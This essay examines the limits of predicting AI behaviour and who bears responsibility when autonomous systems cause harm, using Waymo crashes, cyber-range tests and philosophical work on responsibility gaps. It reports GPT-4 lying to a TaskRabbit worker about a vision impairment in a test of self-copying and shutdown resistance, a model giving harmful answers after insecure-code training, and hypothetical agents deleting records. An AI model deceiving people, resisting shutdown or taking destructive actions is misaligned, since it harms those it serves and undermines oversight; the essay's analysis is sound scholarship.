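Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has much more experience of real use than any laboratory test could provide, yet its cars still do things that nobody would have guessed. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a car that a routing error sent onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025. The car was not cleared for freeways, so it stopped in the right-hand lane. Other drivers went round it for more than two minutes. Then an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of the truck's passengers complained of back pain.

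Waymo's overall crash record is fairly regular. The company reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It estimates the rate for human drivers in the same areas at 3.77. This is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. With that many crashes, chance alone would shift Waymo's rate by only about 15% either way. For crashes that cause serious injury or death, the reduction is 95%.

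Waymo calculated these figures itself, and the figure for human drivers is partly an estimate. Waymo raises it to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also adjusts the figure for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies must report crashes but not mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, which don't publish their mileage. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives the results for Waymo's first 50 million miles or so in four cities. Injury crashes were 81%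 less frequent than for human drivers, very close to Waymo's own figure. The rate of all crashes that people would normally report was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, though the sample there was small. A crash rate that is reliable for the whole fleet can therefore be a poor guide to how the cars will perform in a new city.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, calling its cars an "imminent hazard". Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that on 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a stretch of freeway closed for construction. Another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. After the ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in every city, for the second time that year, but continued to give more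 than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

No one could have predicted these incidents from the crash record, because the human benchmark leaves out freeways and Waymo had offered freeway rides to the public in California for only a year. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have added to its crash rate, even though a car that drives through a construction site could hit a worker. The three cars all ran Waymo's software and made the same mistake at the same closure, which shows how copies of a program can fail together.

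By November, though, this kind of mistake was no longer a surprise. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. Waymo's changes to the software did not solve the problem. The report also lists trouble with flooded streets, school buses and a power cut. A human driver would recognise each of these ordinary events, but listing all such events in advance is not easy.

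Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua about another limit of the record. Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so the system on the road today may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. Strictly speaking, each change starts a new test. After a small change, most of the old evidence probably still applies, but someone has to judge how much, and they can't do that from crash statistics alone.

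### A limit that held for one model

AI companies often replace a whole model within months, which makes evidence from earlier tests harder to use. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulated network of a small, weakly defended company. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

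AISI spent five months building a harder test, called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would pass it. On 1 December AISI announced that two had passed.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which models with no login details had to get administrative control of the systems a fictional company used for sensitive research. AISI had not planted any way into the network. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

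The conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. So the result doesn't show that they could break into a well-defended company. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same test, which shows a large difference between models.

Someone who tested GPT-5.6 Sol might reasonably have concluded that a network like this was safe from AI agents. This argument for bounded harm would have depended on what the model was unable to do, and the next model made it worthless. A limit on what a model is allowed to access, such as a spending cap on a payment card, doesn't become outdated in the same way, though a more capable model may find a way round a badly made one. Engadget reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber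 risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

Forecasts of the trend have not kept up either. AISI estimates the length of the longest cybersecurity tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 had revised the figure to 4.7 months. The earlier estimate implies growth by a factor of 2.8 over a year, and the later one 5.9. Newer models then exceeded the revised trend as well. The forecasters correctly predicted that capability would grow, but a company that planned its defences around the predicted pace would have underestimated it twice in a few months.

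Testing each new model from scratch is also expensive when the tasks are long. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. It succeeded in all 12 runs, which shows with 95% confidence only that it succeeds at least 78% of the time. That is enough to show that an attack is possible. But showing that an agent misbehaves less than once in a million tasks would take 3 million runs. At the same cost per run, that would come to about $500 million, and checking the results would probably take longer than the model stayed in use.

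### Is prediction the underlying problem?

People who work on AI safety usually describe their main task as alignment, or building AI systems whose values match our own. The philosophers Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that alignment depends on prediction, because we cannot know whether a system is aligned without knowing what kinds of outcome it will tend to bring about. They call this the prediction problem and suspect that it has no solution for systems more intelligent than we are.

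Deep Blue's programmers could predict its results from its goal without predicting its moves. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that modern AI systems are different because nobody writes a goal into them. A system acquires whatever goals it has in training, and we have to infer them from what it does. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Let out and given red paint, it paints the ground, because it had learned to favour red ground rather than to solve mazes. Its behaviour in the maze fitted both goals equally well. Emergent misalignment is a real example of much the same difficulty, since performance on coding tasks would not have shown what else the training had changed.

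Their argument that the problem may be insoluble goes as follows:

1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty how its own deliberation will turn out, because it has to weigh the reasons to find out.
2. A method for predicting whether a system is safe would have to be simpler than the system.
3. A sufficiently intelligent system could use any method that is simpler than itself.
4. So if there were a method that predicted with certainty whether the system would decide to do harm, the system could use it to predict its own deliberation.
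5. So there is no such method.

This argument has a stronger conclusion than the one from the halting problem, which rules out only a method that works for every program, but it is less secure. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that step 1 rests on intuition, and they accept that the argument doesn't apply to merely probable predictions. People make those about themselves all the time. For example, you can be fairly sure, without thinking it over, that you won't have ice cream for dinner.

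The argument also doesn't cover cases in which safety doesn't depend on what the system decides, such as the chess program that can only choose moves or an agent that can only spend £100 from a prepaid card. Such a system can predict that the harm will stay small without predicting what it will choose, so there is no conflict with step 1.

One of Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's two worries about relying on probability comes from the good regulator theorem, a result from 1970 that people often summarise as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If so, anything that could control a very intelligent AI system would have to be about as complex as the system, and just as much in need of control. But the theorem concerns only the simplest regulators that do their job as well as possible, and shows only that they respond to each state of the system in one fixed way. A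 regulator that only has to prevent the worst outcomes can ignore most of what the system is doing, just as a circuit breaker stops a house from catching fire without any model of the television or the kettle.

Their other worry is harder to answer: when the stakes are very high, a probable prediction is good enough only if someone can prove how far wrong it might be. Nobody can do that for present AI systems outside the conditions in which the systems were tested. Waymo's crash rate has a known margin of error on city streets, but that margin does not cover a closed freeway. Jones and his co-authors made useful forecasts, but even by their best reported figure, 14% were wrong by more than a factor of ten. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that occasionally swears at a customer, but it is not nearly good enough for a system that might help someone make a biological weapon, unless something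 other than the forecast limits the damage.

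## Does it excuse people that they could not foresee the harm?

When a machine does harm that nobody expected, the people who built or ran it often say that they couldn't have known. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that this excuse is sound for machines that learn, and that nobody is responsible for the harm in those cases. His critics reply that he should have looked for responsibility earlier, in the decision to start the machine. The excuse is much weaker if people already knew at that point that they couldn't predict what the machine would do.

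### Matthias's argument

An operator can control an ordinary machine by following its manual, which describes how the machine will behave. We hold the operator responsible if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes. Matthias thought that this way of assigning responsibility fails for learning machines, because they change their own rules as they run and no manual can describe what they will do.

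One of his examples is a system of lifts in an office tower, which learns by trial and error to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had been adjusting itself to the building's traffic ever since it began work. The argument runs as follows:

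1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it.
2. They have control over it only if they can predict what it will do.
3. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do.
4. So they are not responsible for what it does.
5. Nobody else has more control than they do, so nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or face a responsibility gap. He called it unrealistic to stop using them, because tasks such as traffic control and planetary exploration are too complex for simpler programs. Sparrow chose stopping in the case of autonomous weapons, and the predictability principle, as stated, requires it for every unpredictable program.

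*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the same argument to AI agents, on the grounds that no one, including users and developers, has complete control over what an agent does. But dog owners don't have complete control over their dogs either, and they are sometimes to blame when their dogs bite. The argument works only if people have too little control over agents to be blamed, which is harder to show than that their control is incomplete.

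### What the makers could predict

Matthias's own account of learning is a reason to doubt step 3. He regards errors as unavoidable because a system that learns by trial and error has to try things that don't work. The manufacturer therefore knows before installing the lifts that they will sometimes keep people waiting, even if it doesn't know who will wait, or when. In a footnote, Matthias considers a manufacturer who knows that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, and replies that this is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but people can be responsible without a guarantee. A surgeon who knows that 2% of patients die in an operation is still responsible for deciding whether to operate, even though the surgeon can't say which patients will die.

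Step 2 is also doubtful. The manufacturer could have added a rule that the nearest lift must answer any call that has been waiting for five minutes. This would probably have got the executive to the meeting, and nobody would have had to predict how the system would run the lifts the rest of the time.

Another of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Its developers accept more false alarms so that it will miss fewer cancers. They can't predict which healthy patients will get a false alarm, but they chose the balance between the two kinds of error. Matthias says the developers aren't responsible for the false alarms because they did the best anyone could. But having done their best is a justification, meaning a good reason for the choice, and doesn't show that they had no control.

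That leaves step 1, which is plausible but does not say when people need to have the control.

### The drunk driver

A drunk driver who hits a child may have been unable to brake in time. We blame the driver anyway, because they could have taken a taxi. This is called tracing, which means blaming someone for a harm they couldn't prevent at the time if it resulted from an earlier choice they could have made differently.

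Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, points out that a drunk driver is responsible for the loss of control in two ways, by causing it through drinking and by driving in spite of it. Similarly, a developer who lets an unpredictable program keep learning after release helps cause the loss of control, and an operator who knows this and still switches the program on acts in spite of it.

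Blame can also be traced from one person to another. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) give the example of someone who sabotages another person's car and is to blame for the resulting crash. In the same way, negligent engineers can be to blame when a driverless car crashes.

But tracing only identifies an earlier choice, and we still have to ask whether that choice was wrong. People who go to sleep also give up control of themselves for several hours, and we don't usually blame them. Driving drunk is wrong because it endangers other people, even if the driver gets home safely. Similarly, to blame someone for starting a program, we need a reason they should not have started it. Under the final version of the predictability principle, the reason is that the program might do serious harm, and nobody had shown that the harm would stay within an acceptable limit or that someone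 could stop it in time.

Tracing also fails if the person couldn't have foreseen the danger when they made the earlier choice. The philosopher Manuel Vargas imagined a manager who lays people off rudely because he is a jerk. He became a jerk because he decided at 15 that it would make him more popular, and at that age he could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. A computer scientist whose discovery ends up in a dangerous product many years later may be in a similar position. Porter doesn't trace the harm to such a scientist, because the scientist didn't prepare the product for use.

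### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Matthias also imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because this saves battery power. It runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias suggests that perhaps nobody is responsible, since nobody could have foreseen that the robot would gallop. But anyone can foresee that a toy that moves around a home by itself might run into a child. The manufacturer could have limited its speed, which would have worked whatever made the robot speed up.

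People can be responsible for a harm if they could foresee that kind of harm, even if they couldn't foresee the particular event. But it is hard to decide how broadly to describe the kind. If it is "some harm or other", every harm is foreseeable, and if it is "a galloping robot dog injures a child in the living room on Tuesday", none is. One sensible test is whether a careful person could have worked out from the description what precaution to take. Knight Capital needed to foresee only that its router might send unwanted orders, not that a technician would miss the eighth server, because an automatic limit would have stopped the orders whatever the cause. Courts ask a similar question about the kind of harm when they decide who must pay for it.

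The answer can change as people learn more. In 2025, researchers were surprised to find that training a model on insecure code could make it give harmful answers about other subjects. If a company had trained its coding assistant on such code in 2024, and the assistant had started telling customers that AI should enslave humans, the company would have had a fairly good excuse. A critic might still have said that the company should have tested the assistant on other subjects, since engineers commonly retest a whole program after changing part of it. By 2026 a company could no longer use this excuse, because the effect was well known and easy to test for.

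### When is ignorance blameworthy?

Someone who didn't know about a danger may be to blame for not knowing. Knight's staff didn't know that Power Peg was active, for example, but they had emails that mentioned it. Porter distinguishes two ways of falling below a reasonable standard of care. An engineer might remove a safety mechanism to improve performance, knowing this makes the system more dangerous. Or the engineer might fail to notice a danger that a reasonable person would have noticed.

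Philosophers disagree about the second case. Michael Zimmerman has argued that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it results from something they did while knowing it was wrong. On this view, a developer who skips a safety test to save money, knowing she shouldn't, is to blame for whatever the test would have revealed, but a developer who never thought of testing is not. The view is consistent, but it excuses many thoughtless people. Its opponents reply that failing to notice a danger can itself show too little concern for others, as when someone cooks for a friend and forgets the friend's nut allergy.

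We may not have to settle this dispute to deal with unpredictable programs. Suppose two operators each start an AI agent that wipes their company's payroll records, so nobody gets paid that month. The first had tested the agent's permissions and had good evidence that it couldn't reach the records. The second had no idea what it could reach, and knew this. Neither expected the loss, but the second could have found out more or left the agent off. Even on Zimmerman's view, the second operator may be to blame, provided they realised it was wrong to take the risk.

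### Two operators, one accident

Suppose two clinics let the same untested agent reorganise their patients' records without making a backup. The agent deletes 400 records at one clinic and finishes the job without trouble at the other. The two operators knew the same things and took the same risk, so it is hard to see why one should be more to blame than the other. Yet most people would be angrier with the first operator. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made this problem famous in 1976 as "moral luck".

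The control condition seems to imply that both operators are equally to blame, because neither controlled whether the agent would fail. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, notes that people's moral judgements often depend more on how things turn out than on how much control anyone had. Those judgements may be mistaken. A bad result can also make a risk look more obvious than it was.

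Porter prefers Zimmerman's solution, in which the unlucky person is to blame for more things but is not more blameworthy. Both operators are to blame for taking the risk, and the unlucky one is also to blame for the lost records. This seems right because it explains why only one operator has to apologise to patients and try to recover their records, even though an employer would have equal reason to stop trusting both. It also fits the predictability principle, under which both did wrong when they started the agent.

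Bad luck is a weaker excuse for a developer whose program runs very often. Suppose an agent has an independent one-in-a-million chance of destroying something important on each task. A customer who gives it 100 tasks has a 99.99% chance of avoiding a loss. If the developer's customers together give it 10 million tasks, the chance that none of them suffers a loss is about 1 in 22,000. The developer can't reasonably call the first loss bad luck, though the customer who suffers it can.

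### Do responsibility gaps exist?

Tracing finds someone to blame in many of the cases that worried Matthias. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that responsibility gaps are impossible. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something a machine did, even though no human can be blamed for it. Their argument is:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
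2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.
4. In a responsibility gap, blame is fitting but it is impossible to blame anyone.
5. So there are no responsibility gaps.

Step 2 is questionable. Someone who owes £1,000 and has lost all their money still seems to have a reason to repay the debt. The conclusion also depends on how a responsibility gap is defined. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) defines it as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories can assign and how much someone should bear according to our robust intuitions. Such mismatches can certainly exist, although the intuitions may be wrong.

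Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more convincing when they explain why people think there are gaps in responsibility. People assume a bad result calls for blame, when it may have been an accident, and they overlook those who designed, built or approved the machine. They also compare the machine with the wrong sort of human. Sparrow, for example, compared it with a soldier, who would face a war crimes charge for doing what an autonomous weapon might do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think a small child is a better comparison, because small children can't act on moral reasons and nobody blames them. But if a toddler hurts someone with a kitchen knife, we do ask who left it within reach.

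One of Matthias's own cases supports their point about accidents. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias accepts that nobody is to blame and that society bears the cost. He then imagines a vehicle that learns to steer itself and also falls into a hole, which he counts as a responsibility gap. But if the engineers took proper care, the second fall looks like an accident too.

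### The duty to keep control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is the control gap. A person or machine has a control gap if the control it exercises falls short of the moral control it should have, or at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. They measure the shortfall by risk, so a control gap can exist for years before anyone gets hurt. A drunk driver has a control gap because the risk to other people is unacceptable, but a careful driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes does not.

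Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that designers, manufacturers and regulators have a "duty of moral control", which is a duty to close control gaps. One way is to ensure people understand a system well enough to redirect it. Engineers can also add barriers that prevent failures or contain the damage, and regulators can restrict where the system runs, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas. In theory, someone might build a machine that could act on moral reasons. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that a machine can make fewer mistakes than people and still be too dangerous, because we may be right to expect more of machines.

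This duty resembles the final version of the predictability principle, since both apply before any harm occurs and allow people to run a program whose exact behaviour they can't predict. However, the principle requires evidence that the program is safe, while the duty requires the risk to be acceptable, so a harmless program that nobody has examined could satisfy the duty but fail the principle.

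Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also say that a control gap in a machine will be due to a failure by the people behind it, but that conclusion is too hasty. The error in seL4's cache management went undetected through years of testing and use, although the researchers took much more care than most developers do. If the facts determine whether a risk is acceptable, a system that relied on seL4 might have had a control gap that was nobody's fault. If the available evidence determines it, there was no control gap until somebody had reason to suspect the error. The second reading makes it easier to connect control gaps with blame.

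In later work, Veluwenkamp wants to revise the idea of a responsibility gap rather than give it up. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) divides the idea into "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments".

Even if someone is always to blame in principle, some problems remain. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent may keep running after its owner dies, or that an owner may hide behind anonymous shell companies. A hidden owner can be fully to blame without anyone knowing who they are. A dead owner may have been at fault for leaving no way to stop the agent, but can no longer switch it off or apologise. In both cases it would have been better if somebody had checked, before the agent started, that another person could stop it.

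### Too many people to answer

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI leads to an abundance of responsible people. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, which is owing other people an account of what you did and why. He holds that people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they were not at fault.

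His main example, taken from Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of him to shrug and call it bad luck. The child's family can ask him to explain what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control.

Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason to do something doesn't disappear when you fail to do it. If parents have a reason to take their children to the beach today but don't, they should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver took precautions to avoid hitting anyone. Now that he has hit someone, answering to the family is part of the next best thing he can do.

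If the lorry drives itself, engineers, testers, regulators and the owner may all have contributed to the accident, and all had an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians. Kiener concludes that they are all answerable. But the family can't question all of them, and picking out a few would be arbitrary, so sharing out responsibility becomes a practical problem. Kiener (2025) has since developed the example in a book about what he calls the Lorry Driver Paradox.

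*Closing the Responsibility Gap* (December 2025) proposes limiting responsibility mainly to people whose own earlier choice led to the loss of control and who expected to benefit from it. The first condition is a form of tracing. The second is less plausible as a test of blame, since someone who releases a dangerous program for free can be as reckless as a company that sells one. It may be a better guide to who should pay for the harm.

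Someone who believes in responsibility gaps could object that Kiener has changed the subject, because answering for a harm is not the same as being to blame for it. The philosopher David Shoemaker doubts that the lorry driver is even answerable, since the accident doesn't reflect badly on his judgement. Kiener replies that if everyone answers properly, it isn't clear what blame would add, unless the answers reveal that someone was at fault. This is a good defence of the driver, but it would not help a company that had to admit that it knew it couldn't predict or stop its program and ran it anyway.

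Kiener's condition also covers only types of harm that people had an obligation to guard against. It applies to accidents nobody could foresee individually, such as a particular lorry hitting a particular child. But if nobody could have imagined the type of harm, it is hard to see how anyone had that obligation. Kiener offers his condition as sufficient, not necessary, so people might be answerable for such a harm in some other way, but he would have to explain how.

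### How good a reason do people need?

Porter thinks that people who hand a decision to a machine are open to moral criticism for what it does, as if they had done it themselves. These people include the engineers and regulators who prepared and approved the machine as well as the person who uses it. Whether they are to blame depends on whether they were negligent, whether they considered values such as fairness when they assessed the risk, and whether their purpose was good enough to justify the risk.

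In one of Porter's examples, a care home uses robots to help its residents stand up. A resident called Tom gives a robot an instruction in an unusual way while someone is mowing the lawn outside. The robot pulls too hard and leaves him in severe pain. The staff had a good reason to use the robots, which help residents and spare carers a lot of heavy work, so the home may well escape blame under Porter's test.

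In another example, Jacinta's driverless car is taking her to the supermarket when a child runs into the road. Striped shadows from the trees delay the car's sensors, so it asks her to take over too late for her to do anything. Porter regards the trip as morally neutral, and says that a neutral purpose isn't enough to excuse her. So Jacinta seems to be to blame, even if she wasn't negligent.

Porter is this strict because someone who hands a decision to a machine exposes others to harms that might not have happened if a person had done the job. But the machine may also prevent harms that a person would have caused. If Jacinta's car crashes as rarely as Waymo's cars do, it would be odd to blame her for an accident in it when we would excuse a careful driver who hit a child on the same errand. We should judge her choice against what she would otherwise have done. She would need a better reason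 to use the car if she could easily have walked, or if it was more dangerous than her own driving.

### Is blame worth having?

Gogoshin accepts that responsibility gaps exist but denies that AI makes things worse, because she doubts that blaming people does much good. Blame is supposed to discourage wrongdoing, repair relationships and teach people to take moral reasons seriously. She argues that it often does none of these things, and that people can achieve the same aims by other means.

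Gogoshin takes two examples from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Toyota used to punish or fire workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so workers hid their mistakes, and small faults became large ones. The company then began to treat reports of mistakes as useful information and to look for causes in the system, and its cars became known for their quality. Air traffic controllers made far fewer errors after a similar change. Gogoshin recommends replacing blame with what she calls front-end control. Before an AI system is put to use, the people with a legitimate stake in it should know its error rate and agree to its use, and the system should serve the public interest.

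The examples are good evidence that fear of punishment can make people hide mistakes. They don't show how much of Toyota's improvement came from dropping blame, since the company also began to listen to its workers and look for deeper causes. The examples also concern mistakes by people who were trying to do their jobs well, so they don't show that we should stop blaming a company that hides a known danger to sell more products. Gogoshin herself worries about negligent people who release systems too early, and it would be hard to say what they do wrong without something very like blame.

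Her argument doesn't undermine the predictability principle, because the principle is about whether to start a program. Even if nobody ever deserved blame, it could be wrong to run a program that might kill thousands of people. Applying the principle would also require much of the information that front-end control would provide.

### What counts as a true accident?

A harm is a true accident if nobody was at fault for it, either when it happened or earlier. Some true accidents result from risks that people knew about and had good reason to take. For example, a careful driver may be dazzled by the sun, and a well-tested driverless car may hit someone on a road where human drivers would have hit several people. Other true accidents result from dangers that people had no reason to suspect, even after they had checked properly.

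In cases like these, the final version of the principle permits people to run the program if they have the evidence of safety it requires. They have followed the principle even if that evidence turns out to be misleading, as it was for seL4's cache. Operators who knew they had no such evidence can't call the result a true accident if the program might have done serious harm, even though the particular harm was impossible to foresee.

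The programmer who released the early computer worm is harder to judge. By most accounts he expected it to copy itself slowly, and few people then had experience of such programs. If he had good reason to think it would stay slow, he did nothing wrong by the standard of evidence, even though he was mistaken. If he only hoped so, releasing it was wrong, but he is to blame only if he should have realised that. Friedman's hesitation about blaming him is reasonable in that case, though the same excuse would not cover someone who released a similar worm today.

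A true accident of the second sort can therefore usually happen only once. People who run the same program afterwards know about that kind of harm and have to guard against it. After its June 2026 recall over construction zones, for example, Waymo could no longer say that nobody could have foreseen its cars driving into a closed stretch of freeway, as three did in November. Whether Waymo was at fault depends on how carefully it had tested its software changes and whether it had good reason to let the cars back onto freeways.

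## How is responsibility shared among developers, operators and users?

When an AI system does harm, many people have usually contributed to it. The developer, the operator and the user each know things the others don't, and each can often point to someone else's mistake. Several people can still be fully to blame for the same harm, depending on what each could foresee and change.

### Many hands

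Suppose a housing association uses an AI agent to handle repairs. A tenant reports a "funny smell" in the kitchen, and the agent books a cleaner for the following week. The smell comes from a gas leak, which puts the tenant in hospital.

| | Knows | Can change | Can say in defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model | The model, its warnings and who may buy it | "We didn't choose to use it for gas leaks." |
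| Operator (the association) | The buildings, and what tenants report | The agent's permissions, and which reports go to a person | "We couldn't see inside the model, and the developer said it was reliable." |
| User (the tenant) | What the kitchen smells like | The wording of the report, and whether to phone the gas emergency line | "Nobody told me it could mistake gas for dirt." |

In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to a harm as the problem of many hands, a phrase the political scientist Dennis Thompson had used about government officials. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software had errors, its manufacturer had removed the hardware locks that would have made them harmless, and hospital staff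 had got used to dismissing its cryptic error messages.

Sometimes responsibility is hard to assign only because outsiders can't find out who did what, which good records would solve. But even when everyone knows the facts, each contribution may look too minor to explain the harm. People other than developers, operators and users can also share responsibility. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) considers a robot that finds its own way round a hospital. Its engineers have to test it, the hospital has to train the people who run it, and whoever buys it has to check that it won't conflict with the hospital's other procedures.

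### The Rules

In 2010 a group led by the computer scientist Keith Miller began writing a short statement of who is responsible for computing artifacts, which include programs and the machines that run them. They called it "The Rules". Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, report that more than 50 people from nine countries had signed it by then. Version 27 has five rules, which amount to the following:

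1. Designers, developers and deployers are morally responsible for an artifact and its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with others who do the same work or knowingly use the artifact.
2. A person's responsibility doesn't shrink just because more people become involved. Each person answers for the effects that they could reasonably foresee.
3. People who knowingly use an artifact are responsible for how they use it.
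4. Nobody can build or use an artifact responsibly without a reasonable effort to consider the people, customs and other technology around it.
5. Those who make, promote or evaluate an artifact should not deceive users about it or its foreseeable effects.

Rule 2 is the most important for the problem of many hands. Suppose three engineers each learn that the repairs agent overlooks gas leaks. Any of them could delay its release, but none does. If responsibility were a fixed quantity divided equally among them, each would bear a third of it. If another 27 engineers had known and kept quiet, each would bear a thirtieth. But each engineer would have done the same thing in both cases, so the extra colleagues don't seem to make anyone less to blame.

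Compensation is different from blame. If the tenant loses £60,000, the tenant should get £60,000 in total, not £60,000 from every engineer. People may find it natural to divide blame into shares because they are thinking of compensation.

Other people's involvement can still reduce a person's responsibility. An engineer who passes the agent to a competent gas safety team may reasonably leave that check to them. Rule 2 allows for this because having good reason to rely on the team reduces the engineer's responsibility, however many people are in it.

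A weakness of Rule 2 is that people can limit their responsibility by learning as little as possible. The word "reasonably" partly prevents this, since it covers what a person should have foreseen, and Rule 4 requires some effort to find out. The Rules also don't settle who answers for effects that nobody could reasonably foresee.

Grodzinsky and colleagues find it ironic that most software developers disclaim all warranties, even for the intended use of their products. A disclaimer may affect who has to pay, but under The Rules it can't remove a moral responsibility. Grodzinsky and colleagues also advise anyone who plans an unintended use to ask the artifact's creator about it first. This advice was sensible for a payroll program but is harder to apply to a general AI model, which developers sell for almost any purpose, so nobody can say whether sorting reports of gas leaks is an intended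 use.

### Programs that change after release

Before The Rules, the same three computer scientists asked in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2008) whether a program could change itself so much that its designer was no longer responsible for it. They were replying to the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who had argued that computers are, or may soon be, moral agents.

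They picture an agent whose behaviour is determined by a table of entries. They hold that if nothing can modify the table, the agent is not a moral agent and its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. This is clear to anyone who looks at the design, though a user who sees only the behaviour might miss it. They conclude that the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility even when the agent can modify its whole table, learns, and forms something like intentions.

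The best reason for this conclusion is that responsibility can be traced back to the designer's earlier choices. The designer chose to let the agent modify itself, and also chose what it would learn from and whether anyone could reset it.

The reason for holding designers responsible also applies to operators who change the program. Suppose the housing association fine-tunes the repairs agent on ten years of its own records, in which staff wrongly filed most reports of smells as cleaning jobs. The association designed this change and the developer did not choose the records, so the reason now applies mainly to the association.

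The developer may still share the blame. If it sells fine-tuning as a service, it can foresee that some customers will use bad data, and since 2025 it has been able to learn that narrow training can alter a model's behaviour on other subjects. It could warn customers or test the altered models. It would have a much better excuse if the association had promised to keep a safeguard and then secretly removed it. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't repair or recall the copies, so it has to think about such changes before it publishes.

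Responsibility depends more on what people could change than on whether we call them developers or operators. When CrowdStrike released a faulty update in 2024, its customers ran the software but had no way to hold back the file that crashed their computers, so it would be unreasonable to blame them for not testing it.

### Who pressed the button?

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, looks for responsibility at the moment when someone starts the machine. He begins with an experiment by the Alignment Research Center, which tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy itself and resist shutdown. GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The researchers had nudged it at two points, including just before the lie, but had not told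 it to lie.

Calderonio compares this to an automatic car factory where a person only has to press a start button, and the robots then can't stop until they finish the car or fail. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts and produce a car that works but differs from the design. He argues that the robots did not decide to do this, because their program already allowed them to adapt. But he also thinks it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button entirely responsible for a change they could neither foresee nor control.

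He says that a machine can't object to being started, unlike a complex organism, which can choose not to respond to a stimulus. Someone has to start even a large model, although a critic might reply that such models develop abilities nobody programmed, which makes it harder to predict what they will do once started.

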